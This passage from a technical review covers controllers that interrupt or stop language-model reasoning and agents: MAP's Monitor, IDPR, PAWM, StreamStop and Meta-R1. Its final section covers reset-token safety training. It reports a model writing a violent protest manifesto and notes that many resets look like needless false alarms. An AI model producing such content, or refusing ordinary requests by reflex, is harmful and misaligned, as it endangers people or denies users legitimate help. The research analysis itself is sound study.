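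Removing the Monitor lowered the share of three-disk problems solved to 27% and raised invalid moves from zero to 31%. Removing the search lowered the share solved almost as much, to 32%, which is about one more problem than without the Monitor. The scoring also favours the Monitor, because a problem counts as solved only if the solution contains no invalid move. A filter for invalid moves can therefore raise the score even if the planning is no better.

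In one run, MAP failed on six problems, although the Monitor made no mistakes in any of them. In all six, MAP made moves that brought it no closer to the goal, and in five it returned to a position it had already visited. All those moves were legal, and no module was responsible for detecting loops. Learned suppression in the brain is supposed to handle actions like these, which are possible but repeatedly fail to bring progress.

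MAP's results on other tasks were mixed. On a disguised block-stacking task called Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 27% of problems, compared with 11% for the best alternative. On a route-finding task where the rewards changed partway through, it solved 48%, while GPT-4 with worked examples solved 54%.

MAP's gains required much more computation. A three-disk problem took an average of 149 calls to GPT-4 and about 109,000 tokens of input, compared with one call and 811 tokens for the prompt with two worked examples. The Monitor accounted for 46 of those calls and half of the text that MAP generated, though a few lines of code could check the same rules. A version that reused earlier results needed only 42 calls and solved 77% of problems. Tree-of-thought used 46 calls and solved 6%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain MAP's success.

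That success is harder to credit to the brain, because the Monitor checks a proposed action against written rules, whereas in conflict-monitoring theory the anterior cingulate detects conflict between actions. The Monitor rejects an illegal move even when it is the only move the Actor strongly favors, so there is no conflict to detect. When the Actor favors two legal moves equally, conflict is at its maximum, but the Monitor accepts both. Its prompt for the puzzle doesn't mention the brain. A programmer might also have GPT-4 check moves against the prompt's two rules without knowing about the cingulate.

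### The same puzzles with newer models

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reasoning models of 2025 usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks and no added modules. MAP had solved 24% of problems in a delivery-planning task from the PlanBench collection. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% on four PlanBench tasks, including versions of the delivery task and Mystery Blocksworld, with or without helper agents. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes results in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks that included arrangements of up to 477 blocks.

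Added structure still helps some models. The PDDL study builds its agents around a formal language for planning problems. With these agents, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four tasks, and it did much worse without them.

Longer puzzles also remain difficult. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions, then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues interpret the abrupt drop as a sign of brittle shortcuts, because they expected genuine step-by-step reasoning to decline gradually.

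Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi suggests a simpler explanation. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so if each move is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx p^{\,2^n-1}$$

If p is 99.9%, a model would solve the puzzle 99% of the time with three disks, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so occasional slips can make accuracy collapse abruptly. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell as expected if small random errors were accumulating, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

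Random slips are also the kind that a plain design can catch. Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER, which uses a separate model call for each move and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that show warning signs, such as the wrong format, and asks again. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

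$$P(\text{right move wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose p is 99%. With a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million, so a million-move puzzle has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. This assumes the votes are independent, and mistakes shared across votes would not cancel out.

MAKER solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models without reasoning training. It discards suspicious answers and asks for new ones, which is a small stop-and-reconsider mechanism that takes nothing from neuroscience. Meyerson and colleagues even recommend against giving agents human-like roles. The result doesn't show that MAKER plans better than MAP, because MAKER received the division into steps in advance and had to execute them reliably, while MAP had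 to work out a plan.

### Borrowing less of the brain, or more

Other projects borrow from the brain to different degrees. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) cites research on human cognitive control only to motivate its experimental design. The agents chose among six responses, including two ordinary options, a veto and a deferral. They had separate components for reasons, memories and vetoes, which Jia could remove one at a time.

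Removing the veto component lowered the agents' responsiveness to reasons for a veto by at least 0.99 in all seven datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score subtracts needless changes of action from correct ones, so an agent that vetoed everything would score zero. This is strong evidence that the component controlled the behaviour, but it does not show whether the agents can recognise a mistake. In a related test, two models followed the relevant record perfectly, but that record contained the code for the right action, so they could have followed it without judging anything for themselves.

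Jia also gave the models the decisive record from a different event. GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. Jia then added a simple local check of whether the record belonged to the current event and whether the chosen action matched it. If the record came from another event, the agent deferred. This reduced both rates to 3% without a second model call.

Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoAgent*, borrow a little more from neuroscience. Their agent simulates a person in a difficult situation, such as someone whose colleague has taken credit for an idea. They say the anterior cingulate inspired its controller, but only as a functional analogy, and explicitly not as a neural simulation. The agent finds the 30 emotional memories closest in meaning to the situation and keeps the 10 of these with the highest emotional salience.

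PsychoAgent retrieved 93% of the memories the team had marked in advance as critical, compared with 50% when it ranked them only by similarity in meaning. But each scenario had only 36 emotional memories, so the first filter removed just six and the second did most of the selecting. The result mainly shows that the memories marked as critical also had high salience scores. Five people rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher on average, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test whether the agent stopped to reconsider.

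Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, borrows the most from the brain and builds the modules into the network itself. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It is tiny, with 3.7 million parameters, and has counterparts of the thalamus, hippocampus, amygdala, prefrontal cortex and cerebellum. Jeong added these in stages and compared seven versions on two artificial tasks.

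The network has two memory banks, one for each task, and the prefrontal module cut the share of attention that went to the wrong bank from 25% to 0.2%. Training had directly rewarded this separation. Performance on the tasks didn't improve. In recalling which value went with which key, an ordinary transformer was right 5.1% of the time and the full miniature brain 4.7%. All seven versions got the arithmetic task completely right. The recall task was too hard and the arithmetic task too easy for any benefit to show.

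The miniature brain also shows how little an anatomical name can mean. Jeong points out that the cerebellar module is mathematically equivalent to part of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, though it operates on the memory rather than the parameters. Jeong also lists the basal ganglia and the anterior cingulate, the regions most relevant to stopping, among those still missing.

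### Proposals for Go and NoGo gates

Several researchers have proposed adding such modules but have not reported results for these designs. Jeong suggests a go/no-go circuit that would learn which memory bank to use, and a conflict monitor that would redirect attention when too much of it went to the wrong bank. Both would control where the network looks for information, but neither would stop an answer or an action. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that a transformer resembles the hippocampus and should work alongside structurally different modules, including an executive gate modelled on the basal ganglia.

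Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026), in *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, give the most precise proposal, for an agent with a body rather than a language model. Their gate g reduces a motor command u to

$$m = (1-g)\,u, \qquad g = \max\!\big(\sigma(\kappa(\epsilon-\theta)),\; g_{\text{context}}\big)$$

where ε measures how much the latest observation surprised the agent, θ is the level of surprise at which the command loses half its strength, κ sets how sharply the gate responds, and the context term keeps the body still during imagination or sleep. A very surprising event pushes g toward 1 and the movement stops.

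Grinberg and colleagues compare this to the basal ganglia's constant inhibition of movement, but their default is the opposite, because movement goes ahead unless surprise or context suppresses it. A gate driven by surprise is more like the fast pause that follows a striking event than the NoGo pathway, which learns from disappointing results.

Direct copies of these circuits exist outside language models. *Bio-realistic Neural Network Implementation on Loihi 2 with Izhikevich Neurons* (2023) puts the direct and indirect pathways on a brain-inspired computer chip and uses them for a go/no-go task. It represents dopamine as a variable in the model neurons rather than simulating the cells that release it. Wiecki and Frank also ran their brain model, which has a fast route from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, on the stop-signal task. No published language model seems to have a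 working copy of either the indirect pathway or the subthalamic stop.

One obstacle is that OpAL, the mathematical model of the two pathways, stores a Go weight and a NoGo weight for each action. That works when there are a few buttons to press, but a language model rarely words the same line of reasoning the same way twice. A NoGo module would have to detect when a new step resembles one that failed before, and it would probably have to learn to do so from hidden states, as a probe does.

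### What would show that the neural details matter?

If a coding agent makes fewer mistakes after a team adds a NoGo module, the cause may be extra computing time, extra information, or having a second check of any kind. The team can show that the brain's design matters only if the module beats an equally large generic checker that receives the same rules, examples, hidden states and feedback, and uses the same amount of computation. Both should also have the same false-alarm rate, so that neither catches more mistakes simply by stopping more often.

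The existing studies control for some of these things but not all of them.

| What the researchers removed | What took its place | Same information? | Similar computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP's Monitor | nothing | mostly, since the Actor also knows the rules | no |
| PsychoAgent's emotional ranking | ranking by similarity | same number of memories | yes |
| The decisive record, in Jia's equal-length test | a prompt of the same length without it | no | yes |
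| The miniature brain's added modules | nothing | yes | nearly |

Jia's equal-length test shows why matching computation alone isn't enough. A small model was right 90% of the time with the record and 32.5% without it. Both versions used exactly the same number of tokens, but only the one with the record had the information it needed.

Mondal and colleagues' comparison of MAP with tree-of-thought comes closest to the right one. Tree-of-thought's evaluator judges both whether a step is valid and whether it is promising, making it a kind of generic checker. Even with prompts taken from MAP, tree-of-thought solved only 6% of the three-disk problems, although just 4% of its moves were invalid. This suggests that MAP's organisation matters. But MAP also sets intermediate goals and sends explanations back to the Actor, and neither feature is specific to the brain. Mondal and colleagues trace the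 search and the intermediate goals to early AI research.

None of these four studies makes the full comparison. It may not be possible for MAP's Monitor, because the Monitor is already a generic checker and both sides of the experiment would be the same. Self-critique, in which a model reviews its own plan, would be a natural baseline for a more brain-like design. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) applies it to several of the same planning tasks without any modules named after brain regions.

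A better candidate for the test is a feature that generic checkers lack, such as the separate Go and NoGo weights of OpAL*. In simulations, their advantage was clearest when rewards were rare and there were many possible actions. A coding agent looking for an obscure bug faces similar conditions, since most of the fixes it tries will fail. Researchers could train two controllers on the same record of failed and successful fixes, one with the two weights and one with a single score, and compare how many bugs the agent solves with each. If the two weights don't help even there, where they should help most according to the theory, there would be little reason to copy them.

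## Can a trained controller decide when to interrupt a model?

A useful controller can be a small network trained on records of which interruptions helped and which did harm. It doesn't have to copy a brain circuit. Researchers have built such controllers for two opposing decisions.

A controller can decide whether a model should *stop to think*, holding back a quick answer so that slower reasoning takes over. It can also decide whether a model that has been reasoning for a while should *stop thinking* and answer. If the controller fails to hold back a bad quick answer, the user receives it, whereas cutting off reasoning too soon may remove the step that would have corrected the answer.

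### Holding back a quick answer

In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) built a controller for the first decision. They compare their system, IDPR (Inhibitory Deliberative Problem Reasoning), to the way people suppress a ready response, but they describe this as a computational analogy and make no claim about biology.

IDPR uses two language models with seven billion parameters each. The fast model gives only a final answer, about five tokens long. The controller then receives the question, the answer, a label for the dataset the question came from, and measurements of how the model produced the answer. These measurements include the average probability of the answer's tokens, the gap between the two leading candidates for each token, whether the answer has a readable format, and signs of repetition. If the controller holds the answer back, the slow model works through the problem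 from the beginning, and its answer replaces the fast model's.

To train the controller, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and graded each pair of answers. The benefit of slow reasoning on a problem is

$$\Delta Q = \alpha\,(A_s - A_f) - \rho\,(F_s - F_f)$$

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, F is a penalty for an unreadable answer, and the subscripts stand for slow and fast. The weights α and ρ set how much each part matters. The controller learns to predict this benefit and the cost C of the slow reasoning, and combines the two predictions into a score:

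$$S = \widehat{\Delta Q} - \lambda\,\widehat{C}_s$$

It holds the answer back if S reaches a threshold τ. He and Feng tried different thresholds on 2,000 separate problems and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy while keeping slow calls within a limit. They then tested the system on 5,000 new problems, half of them school maths and the other half harder.

IDPR held back 410 of the quick answers (8.2%). The table compares it with other ways of choosing 410 answers. The counts follow from He and Feng's percentages.

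| Answers held back | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 47.90% |
| Chosen at random | 55 | 112 | 46.76% |
| Smallest gap between leading tokens | 47 | 50 | 47.84% |
| Lowest average token probability | 87 | 71 | 48.22% |
| Chosen by IDPR | 111 | 60 | 48.92% |

The controller chose better than the simple confidence rules, but the net gain was only 51 problems in 5,000. IDPR also missed most of the fast model's errors, holding back at most 350 of about 2,600 wrong answers.

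Surprisingly, the random row shows that the slow model did about 14 points worse than the fast model on randomly chosen problems, even though it wrote about 6,300 tokens per problem. Formatting may be part of the reason, since the system includes a repair step for slow solutions that lack a readable final answer. Because the slow model was usually worse, the controller had to find the exceptions where it would do better. A stronger slow model might make the same controller look much more useful.

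IDPR's advantage over the best confidence rule came entirely from the harder problems. On school maths, the confidence rule scored slightly higher, 61.04% to 60.96%. The controller is given a label showing which collection each problem comes from, so part of its advantage may come from treating the two collections differently. A system in ordinary use would not have that label.

### When is a slow answer worth its cost?

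A simplified example shows where the threshold should lie. Suppose slow reasoning is right 90% of the time, and its cost is worth five percentage points of accuracy. If the quick answer has a chance p of being right, holding it back changes the expected result by

$$0.90 - p - 0.05$$

which is positive when p is below 85%. A quick answer with a 70% chance of being right should wait, because slow reasoning brings a net benefit of 15 points. One with an 88% chance should go out, although slow reasoning would be slightly more accurate.

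This rule assumes that slow reasoning is right 90% of the time on every question. On a very hard question, the quick answer might have a 40% chance of being right and the slow one 30%. The rule would hold the quick answer back and lose 15 points, including the penalty for slow reasoning. On another question, the quick answer might have an 88% chance and the slow one 99%. The rule would release the quick answer and miss a net gain of six points.

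*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that passing low-confidence cases to a second model can work badly when that model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs. In that case, a system has to predict the difference between the two models, as IDPR tries to do. In IDPR's test on the harder problems, the rule based on token probability slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because it picked problems that neither model could solve.

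He and Feng also score each system on accuracy minus a penalty for the tokens it uses. Their figures imply a penalty of about 20 points of accuracy for each slow call, while the 410 slow calls brought an average gain of about 12 points each. By that measure the best policy was to release every quick answer, which scored 0.479 compared with IDPR's 0.473. IDPR is worth using only if accuracy matters more, or computing time less, than this penalty assumes.

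### Does the controller need to see the answer?

Many systems, called *routers*, decide how much effort to spend from the question alone. He and Feng's distinctive claim is that a controller does better when it can also examine the quick answer, but they did not compare IDPR with a trained router that uses only the question. Their baselines were random choice and confidence rules, and the confidence rules also use the quick answer.

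*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) derives that producing an answer before choosing a route is worthwhile only if the answer is much more informative than the question. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), which studies question answering with retrieved documents, the answer was more informative. Its features predicted the best route with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for features of the question. The question alone doesn't show whether the retrieved passages contain what the model needs.

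Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a small model each question several times and measured how much its answers disagreed in meaning. On school maths, disagreement identified the model's mistakes with an AUC of 0.87, well above what the difficulty of the problem could explain. On artificial arithmetic problems the signal looked similarly strong, but a rule that counted digits and operations in the question did just as well, so measuring disagreement added nothing.

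Sampling also has a price. With k sampled answers per question and a share r of questions passed to the large model, the system is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

where γ is the cost of one large-model answer relative to one small-model answer. With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, the large model must cost more than 14.3 times as much. IDPR largely avoids this problem because it needs only one quick answer of a few tokens.

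A broader comparison tentatively favours looking at the answer, not just the question, when deciding whether to reason. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that can answer with or without extended reasoning. A system that started without reasoning and switched to it when the token probabilities became uncertain was more accurate than question-only routing in five of the six. It used more tokens in all six, so extra computation may explain the difference. Two of the smaller models scored higher with reasoning switched off than with it always on, which suggests that the weak slow model in IDPR is not an isolated case.

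### Warning an agent before it acts

An agent's quick answer is often a command. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model called PAWM to predict trouble before the command runs. A *world model* predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. PAWM works in three steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the program doesn't carry it out yet.
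2. PAWM reads the history and the proposed action, then outputs either a pass or a warning that describes the likely failure and how to avoid it.
3. After a pass, the program carries out the action. After a warning, the agent proposes an action again and can either change its mind or repeat itself.

Wang and colleagues based this design on a pilot study with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. They first trained a model to make a prediction at every step, looking ahead as far as the next subgoal. Most predictions didn't change the agent's action. Of those that did, 77% were warnings about a pitfall, compared with 29% of the rest.

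They then tested whether the warnings alone would be enough. In this gating ablation, another language model classified each prediction and let only some through. They ran it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites.

| Predictions that reached the agent | ScienceWorld tasks solved | Agent calls per ScienceWorld task | WebArena-Lite tasks solved |
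|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 72.7% |
| All | 66.7% | 36.5 | 74.1% |
| Pitfall warnings only | 65.2% | 26.7 | 72.9% |

On ScienceWorld, the warnings alone kept most of the benefit with about a quarter fewer calls to the agent. Letting through only the other predictions worked clearly worse, even though they reached the agent more often. On WebArena-Lite, all the predictions together added only 1.4 points, and the warnings alone added 0.2.

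PAWM itself learns to give no warning when it predicts no problems. In the first stage of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared successful and failed runs of the same task, marked the steps where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning for each. Claude had to base each warning on information available to the agent at that step.

The mix of passes and warnings in the training data then determined how often the model warned. In the original ScienceWorld data, passes far outnumbered warnings. A model trained on it warned at only 3% of steps, and the agent solved 67.2% of tasks. With equal numbers of passes and warnings, the model warned at 26% of steps and the agent solved 72.3%. With twice as many warnings as passes, the model warned at 47% of steps and the agent's success rate fell to 69.9%.

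In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded PAWM when the agent completed the task. This stage supplied much of the final improvement.

| Help given to the agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Solution to a similar task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| PAWM after the first stage | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| PAWM after both stages | 78.9% | 80.4% |

After the first stage of training, PAWM was only slightly better than showing the agent a worked solution to a similar task. Its lead became substantial after reinforcement learning based on whether its warnings led to success. Wang and colleagues also applied the same reinforcement learning to several other kinds of guidance on ScienceWorld, and PAWM still performed better.

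PAWM comes closer to learned suppression than the Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner, which checks moves against written rules. PAWM learned from failures which actions to question, and it improved the results of four agents it had not trained with. But it has to be trained for each environment. It is also impossible to tell from the success rates how many warnings were needless, because the program never carries out the original action when the agent changes its mind.

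### Cutting off thinking that no longer helps

Reasoning for longer can correct an answer, leave it unchanged or make it wrong. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted a model at several points while it worked on a simple problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model had to find Allen's age in ten years, which is 109.

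| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if interrupted | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer after 512 tokens, then used about another 512 confirming it. A controller could have saved those extra tokens. But one that stopped as soon as two successive answers agreed would have returned the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age now.

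In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a controller called StreamStop to decide when to interrupt an agent's reasoning. While the agent reasons about its next action, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters reads each new piece of text. A classifier attached to the small model chooses between WAIT, which lets the reasoning continue, and STOP, which makes the agent act on the reasoning it has. StreamStop doesn't need access to the agent's hidden states or token probabilities.

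To create the training data, Oh and Lee let the agent finish its reasoning and recorded the action it chose. They then went back, cut the same reasoning off every 16 tokens, and recorded which action the agent would have taken at each point. The label y is 1 if that action matches the one after full reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

$$R_t = \gamma^t\,y_t$$

where γ is slightly less than 1, so the reward shrinks as the agent goes on thinking. With γ at 0.99, waiting for ten more checkpoints multiplies the reward by about 0.90. If the chance of a match is now 80%, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance will rise above about 88%. Since the recordings contain the outcome of every possible stopping point, training can calculate the expected reward exactly instead of trying out stops at random.

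In one example, an agent shopping for red and black pumps was looking at the wrong product. Three other stopping rules cut off its reasoning early, when it was considering selecting size 8. StreamStop let the reasoning continue until the agent had noticed that the page offered no choice of colour, and the agent went back to the search results.

The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the average number of reasoning tokens per task in brackets. The last column shows the most successful fixed limit, which stops the reasoning after the same number of tokens every time.

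| Task and agent | Full reasoning | StreamStop (γ = 0.99) | Best fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Qwen3.8 27B | 43.0% (5,945) | 42.8% (3,464) | 39.0% (3,348) |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano | 34.5% (5,374) | 36.3% (3,263) | 32.5% (1,599) |
| Science, Qwen3.8 27B | 52.1% (45,380) | 49.2% (21,665) | 50.1% (12,562) |
| Science, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% (10,980) | 46.1% (8,977) | 45.4% (6,500) |

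The first row is the best evidence for StreamStop. There, StreamStop solved nearly as many tasks as full reasoning with 42% fewer tokens, and more tasks than a fixed limit that used about as many tokens as StreamStop. In the third row, a fixed limit did at least as well as StreamStop with far fewer tokens. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

StreamStop also isn't trained to detect mistakes. It learns whether more thinking would change the action, so it should stop as readily on a settled wrong action as on a settled right one. Oh and Lee trained it only on successful runs, which reduces the number of wrong actions it learned to preserve but can't remove them all. They acknowledge that the action chosen after full reasoning can be wrong.

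### How hard is a fixed limit to beat?

Dong, Qin and Shah compared fixed limits with learned stopping rules across 15 combinations of model and task. Both had to stay within the same cap on *lost* questions, which full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong. On average, the learned rules saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed limits saved 20.5%.

The difference is small on average but large in some individual cases, in both directions. With one model on school maths, the learned rule saved 17 points more than the fixed limit, and on a broad multiple-choice test it saved 14 points less. The extra interruptions also add work, because the model has to produce a provisional answer each time.

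In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight tests and found that none was consistently best. On maths and science questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning. Two of the better methods lowered this to 77.3%. Thought Calibration lowered it to 66.1% and TERMINATOR to 45.0%, though the team had retrained both for the comparison.

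Better stopping could in principle raise accuracy as well as save time. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best of twelve fixed limits for each question, gpt-oss-20b would have scored 89.4%. That figure is too optimistic, because with twelve attempts some answers will be right by luck. But the team also stopped models at random points, and right answers turned wrong more often than chance variation in the output would explain.

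A forced stop also doesn't always end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found signs that models sometimes kept reasoning in the space meant for the final answer. A controller can insert the marker that closes the reasoning, but the model may still write "wait" after it.

### A second model in charge

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the work to a second model, which supervises the reasoning model. The reasoning model has 14 or 32 billion parameters, while the supervising model has only 1.5 billion, or 3 billion in the "Pro" version. The supervising model relies on instructions and worked examples, so it is not a trained controller.

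The supervisor begins by listing the problem's givens, goal and constraints. It also rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and this rating determines the reasoning strategy and the maximum number of steps.

While the reasoning model works, a program counts certain words in each stretch of text. A high count of words such as "let" and "assume" triggers a check for factual or arithmetical errors, and a high count of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" triggers a check for loops or aimless changes of plan. A check also runs if there hasn't been one for a while. If the supervisor finds an error, it writes advice, and the program inserts the advice into the reasoning by setting the probability of each of its tokens to 1. The reasoning model then continues from there.

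When the reasoning reaches its step limit, the program inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished. The limit depends on the difficulty rating made at the start, not on whether the answer now looks right.

The 14-billion-parameter model's average score on three maths tests rose from 84.0% to 85.7% with Meta-R1 and to 87.0% with the Pro version. The larger model's average rose from 87.4% to 88.2% with Meta-R1 and to 89.5% with the Pro version. Token use fell by 24% to 33%. Nearly two of the three points that the smaller model gained with the Pro version came from a competition test with only 30 problems. Soft Thinking, a method with no supervising model, reached 89.2% with the larger model and used about as many tokens as the Pro version.

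Removing one stage at a time shows what each contributes. These figures are for the smaller reasoning model with the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor.

| Version | School maths: accuracy | Tokens | Harder maths: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Full Meta-R1 | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
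| Without monitoring and advice | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| Without the forced ending | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

Monitoring and advice account for most of the gain in accuracy and slightly increase the number of tokens, while planning and the forced ending account for most of the reduction in tokens. Deciding when to correct the model and deciding when to stop it therefore have different effects even within one system. The part that interrupts the model to correct it raises accuracy by 1.4 points on school maths and 0.7 points on harder maths, where 0.7 points is three or four problems out of 500.

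### Both decisions in one controller

*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) describes a single system trained to decide both when to start reasoning and when to stop. It answers multiple-choice questions by reading the probability of each option from a frozen model's hidden state. Before any reasoning, one classifier estimates the chance that reasoning will correct the first answer, and another estimates the chance that reasoning will make it wrong. The system starts reasoning only if the first estimate exceeds the second by a large enough margin. It then checks the option probabilities from time to time and stops reasoning once they are concentrated on one option.

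On 768 questions, immediate answers were right 71.0% of the time and took less than a tenth of a second. The full controller was right 84.4% of the time and took 5.1 seconds on average. Reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens on every question raised accuracy to 85.6% but took 9.4 seconds. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy was 77.1% and the time was 4.8 seconds. Zheng and Chen also tested the second decision separately on identical reasoning, and found that accepting an answer early and cancelling the rest saved 34% of the time and lost two right answers.

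This is good evidence that a controller can learn to allocate thinking time where it helps. Doing so is easier with a few fixed options than with open-ended text, because the system can read its current answer without writing it out.

### What the controllers leave out

The four main systems differ most in what their signal means.

| | IDPR | PAWM | StreamStop | Meta-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | stop to think | stop to think | stop thinking | both |
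| Source of the signal | controller that reads the quick answer | separate model that predicts failure | small model that reads the reasoning | word counts, then a second model |
| What it learns | when slow reasoning beats a quick answer | when to warn, and what to say | when more thinking won't change the action | nothing |
| Cost of a stop | about 6,300 tokens | one more call to the agent | lost chance to correct the action | a check and, if needed, some advice |
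| Main missing part | judging the alternative | checking the new action | warning of errors, and an alternative | learning from consequences |

PAWM also has a running cost, since a model with 27 billion parameters has to examine every proposed action, including those it lets pass.

In IDPR, once the controller holds back a quick answer, the slow answer replaces it without any comparison between the two. A perfect judge would have kept the 60 right answers that slow reasoning replaced with wrong ones, raising the gain from 51 problems to 111. Herd likewise criticized models for accepting their second line of thought too readily. PAWM leaves this judgement to the agent, which sees the warning beside its original proposal, but nothing checks the action it proposes next.

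None of the three trained controllers keeps learning during use, either. When Dong, Qin and Shah moved stopping policies from one task to another, 18 of 44 lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating those policies on questions with known answers from the new task brought them all back within the limit. An operator can recalibrate a controller this way from time to time, if somebody knows the right answers.

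## Can a model be trained to take back what it has begun to write?

The controllers in the last section interrupt the model from outside. Other work trains the model to interrupt itself, with a command that removes text it has already written and lets it write something else. Papers usually call this backtracking too, but *retraction* is a clearer name for removing text from the answer. Most of this work is about safety, where the model retracts something harmful it has begun to write.

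### Starting the answer again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the vocabulary of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. When the model produces this token, the program that delivers the answer shows the user only what follows it. The discarded draft stays in the model's context, so the model can use it while writing the new answer.

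In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to protest violently. An ordinary version of Llama writes it. The version with the reset token writes "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

The training data came from an existing collection in which each request x has a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier judged the fragment unsafe. This gave them openings with enough text to show the harm but little wasted writing. They then *fine-tuned* the models, which means training an existing model further on new examples, to minimise

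$$L = -\log P(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x,\ \text{start of } y^-) \;-\; \log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to follow an unsafe opening with a reset and the safe response. The second trains it to give the safe response directly. Neither term rewards writing the unsafe opening. Diab took the same precaution when training models to delete wrong tokens.

The next training step was *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In one kind of pair, the better response opened unsafely, reset and then answered safely, while the worse was unsafe throughout. In the other kind, the better response was safe and uninterrupted, while the worse broke off, reset and ended unsafely.

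The second kind of pair was meant to discourage needless resets, but its worse response both resets needlessly and ends unsafely, so the model could learn to avoid it from the ending alone. A pair in which both responses end safely would have isolated the needless reset. Zhang and colleagues mention that option but did not try it.

| Model and training | Reset rate on safety tests | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness score |
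|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, both stages without resets | – | 10.8% | 5.20 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to reset | 2.4% | 9.0% | 4.88 |
| Gemma, both stages with resets | 60.6% | 6.1% | 4.96 |
| Llama, both stages without resets | – | 5.2% | 6.68 |
| Llama, fine-tuned to reset | 0.2% | 4.8% | 6.82 |
| Llama, both stages with resets | 49.9% | 1.5% | 7.12 |

Fine-tuning alone achieved little because the models hardly ever used the token. After the preference stage they used it constantly, and unsafe answers became much rarer. On a separate set of ordinary questions, helpfulness fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Llama.

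Many of the resets were probably false alarms. Llama reset on about 515 of the 1,033 test requests, although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 54. Some of the drafts may have been worse than that version's answers, since a safe start matters less when the model can start again. But in the manifesto example the draft contained only the word "Sure", so the reset must have depended mainly on the request. In such cases, the token works as a slightly delayed refusal. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

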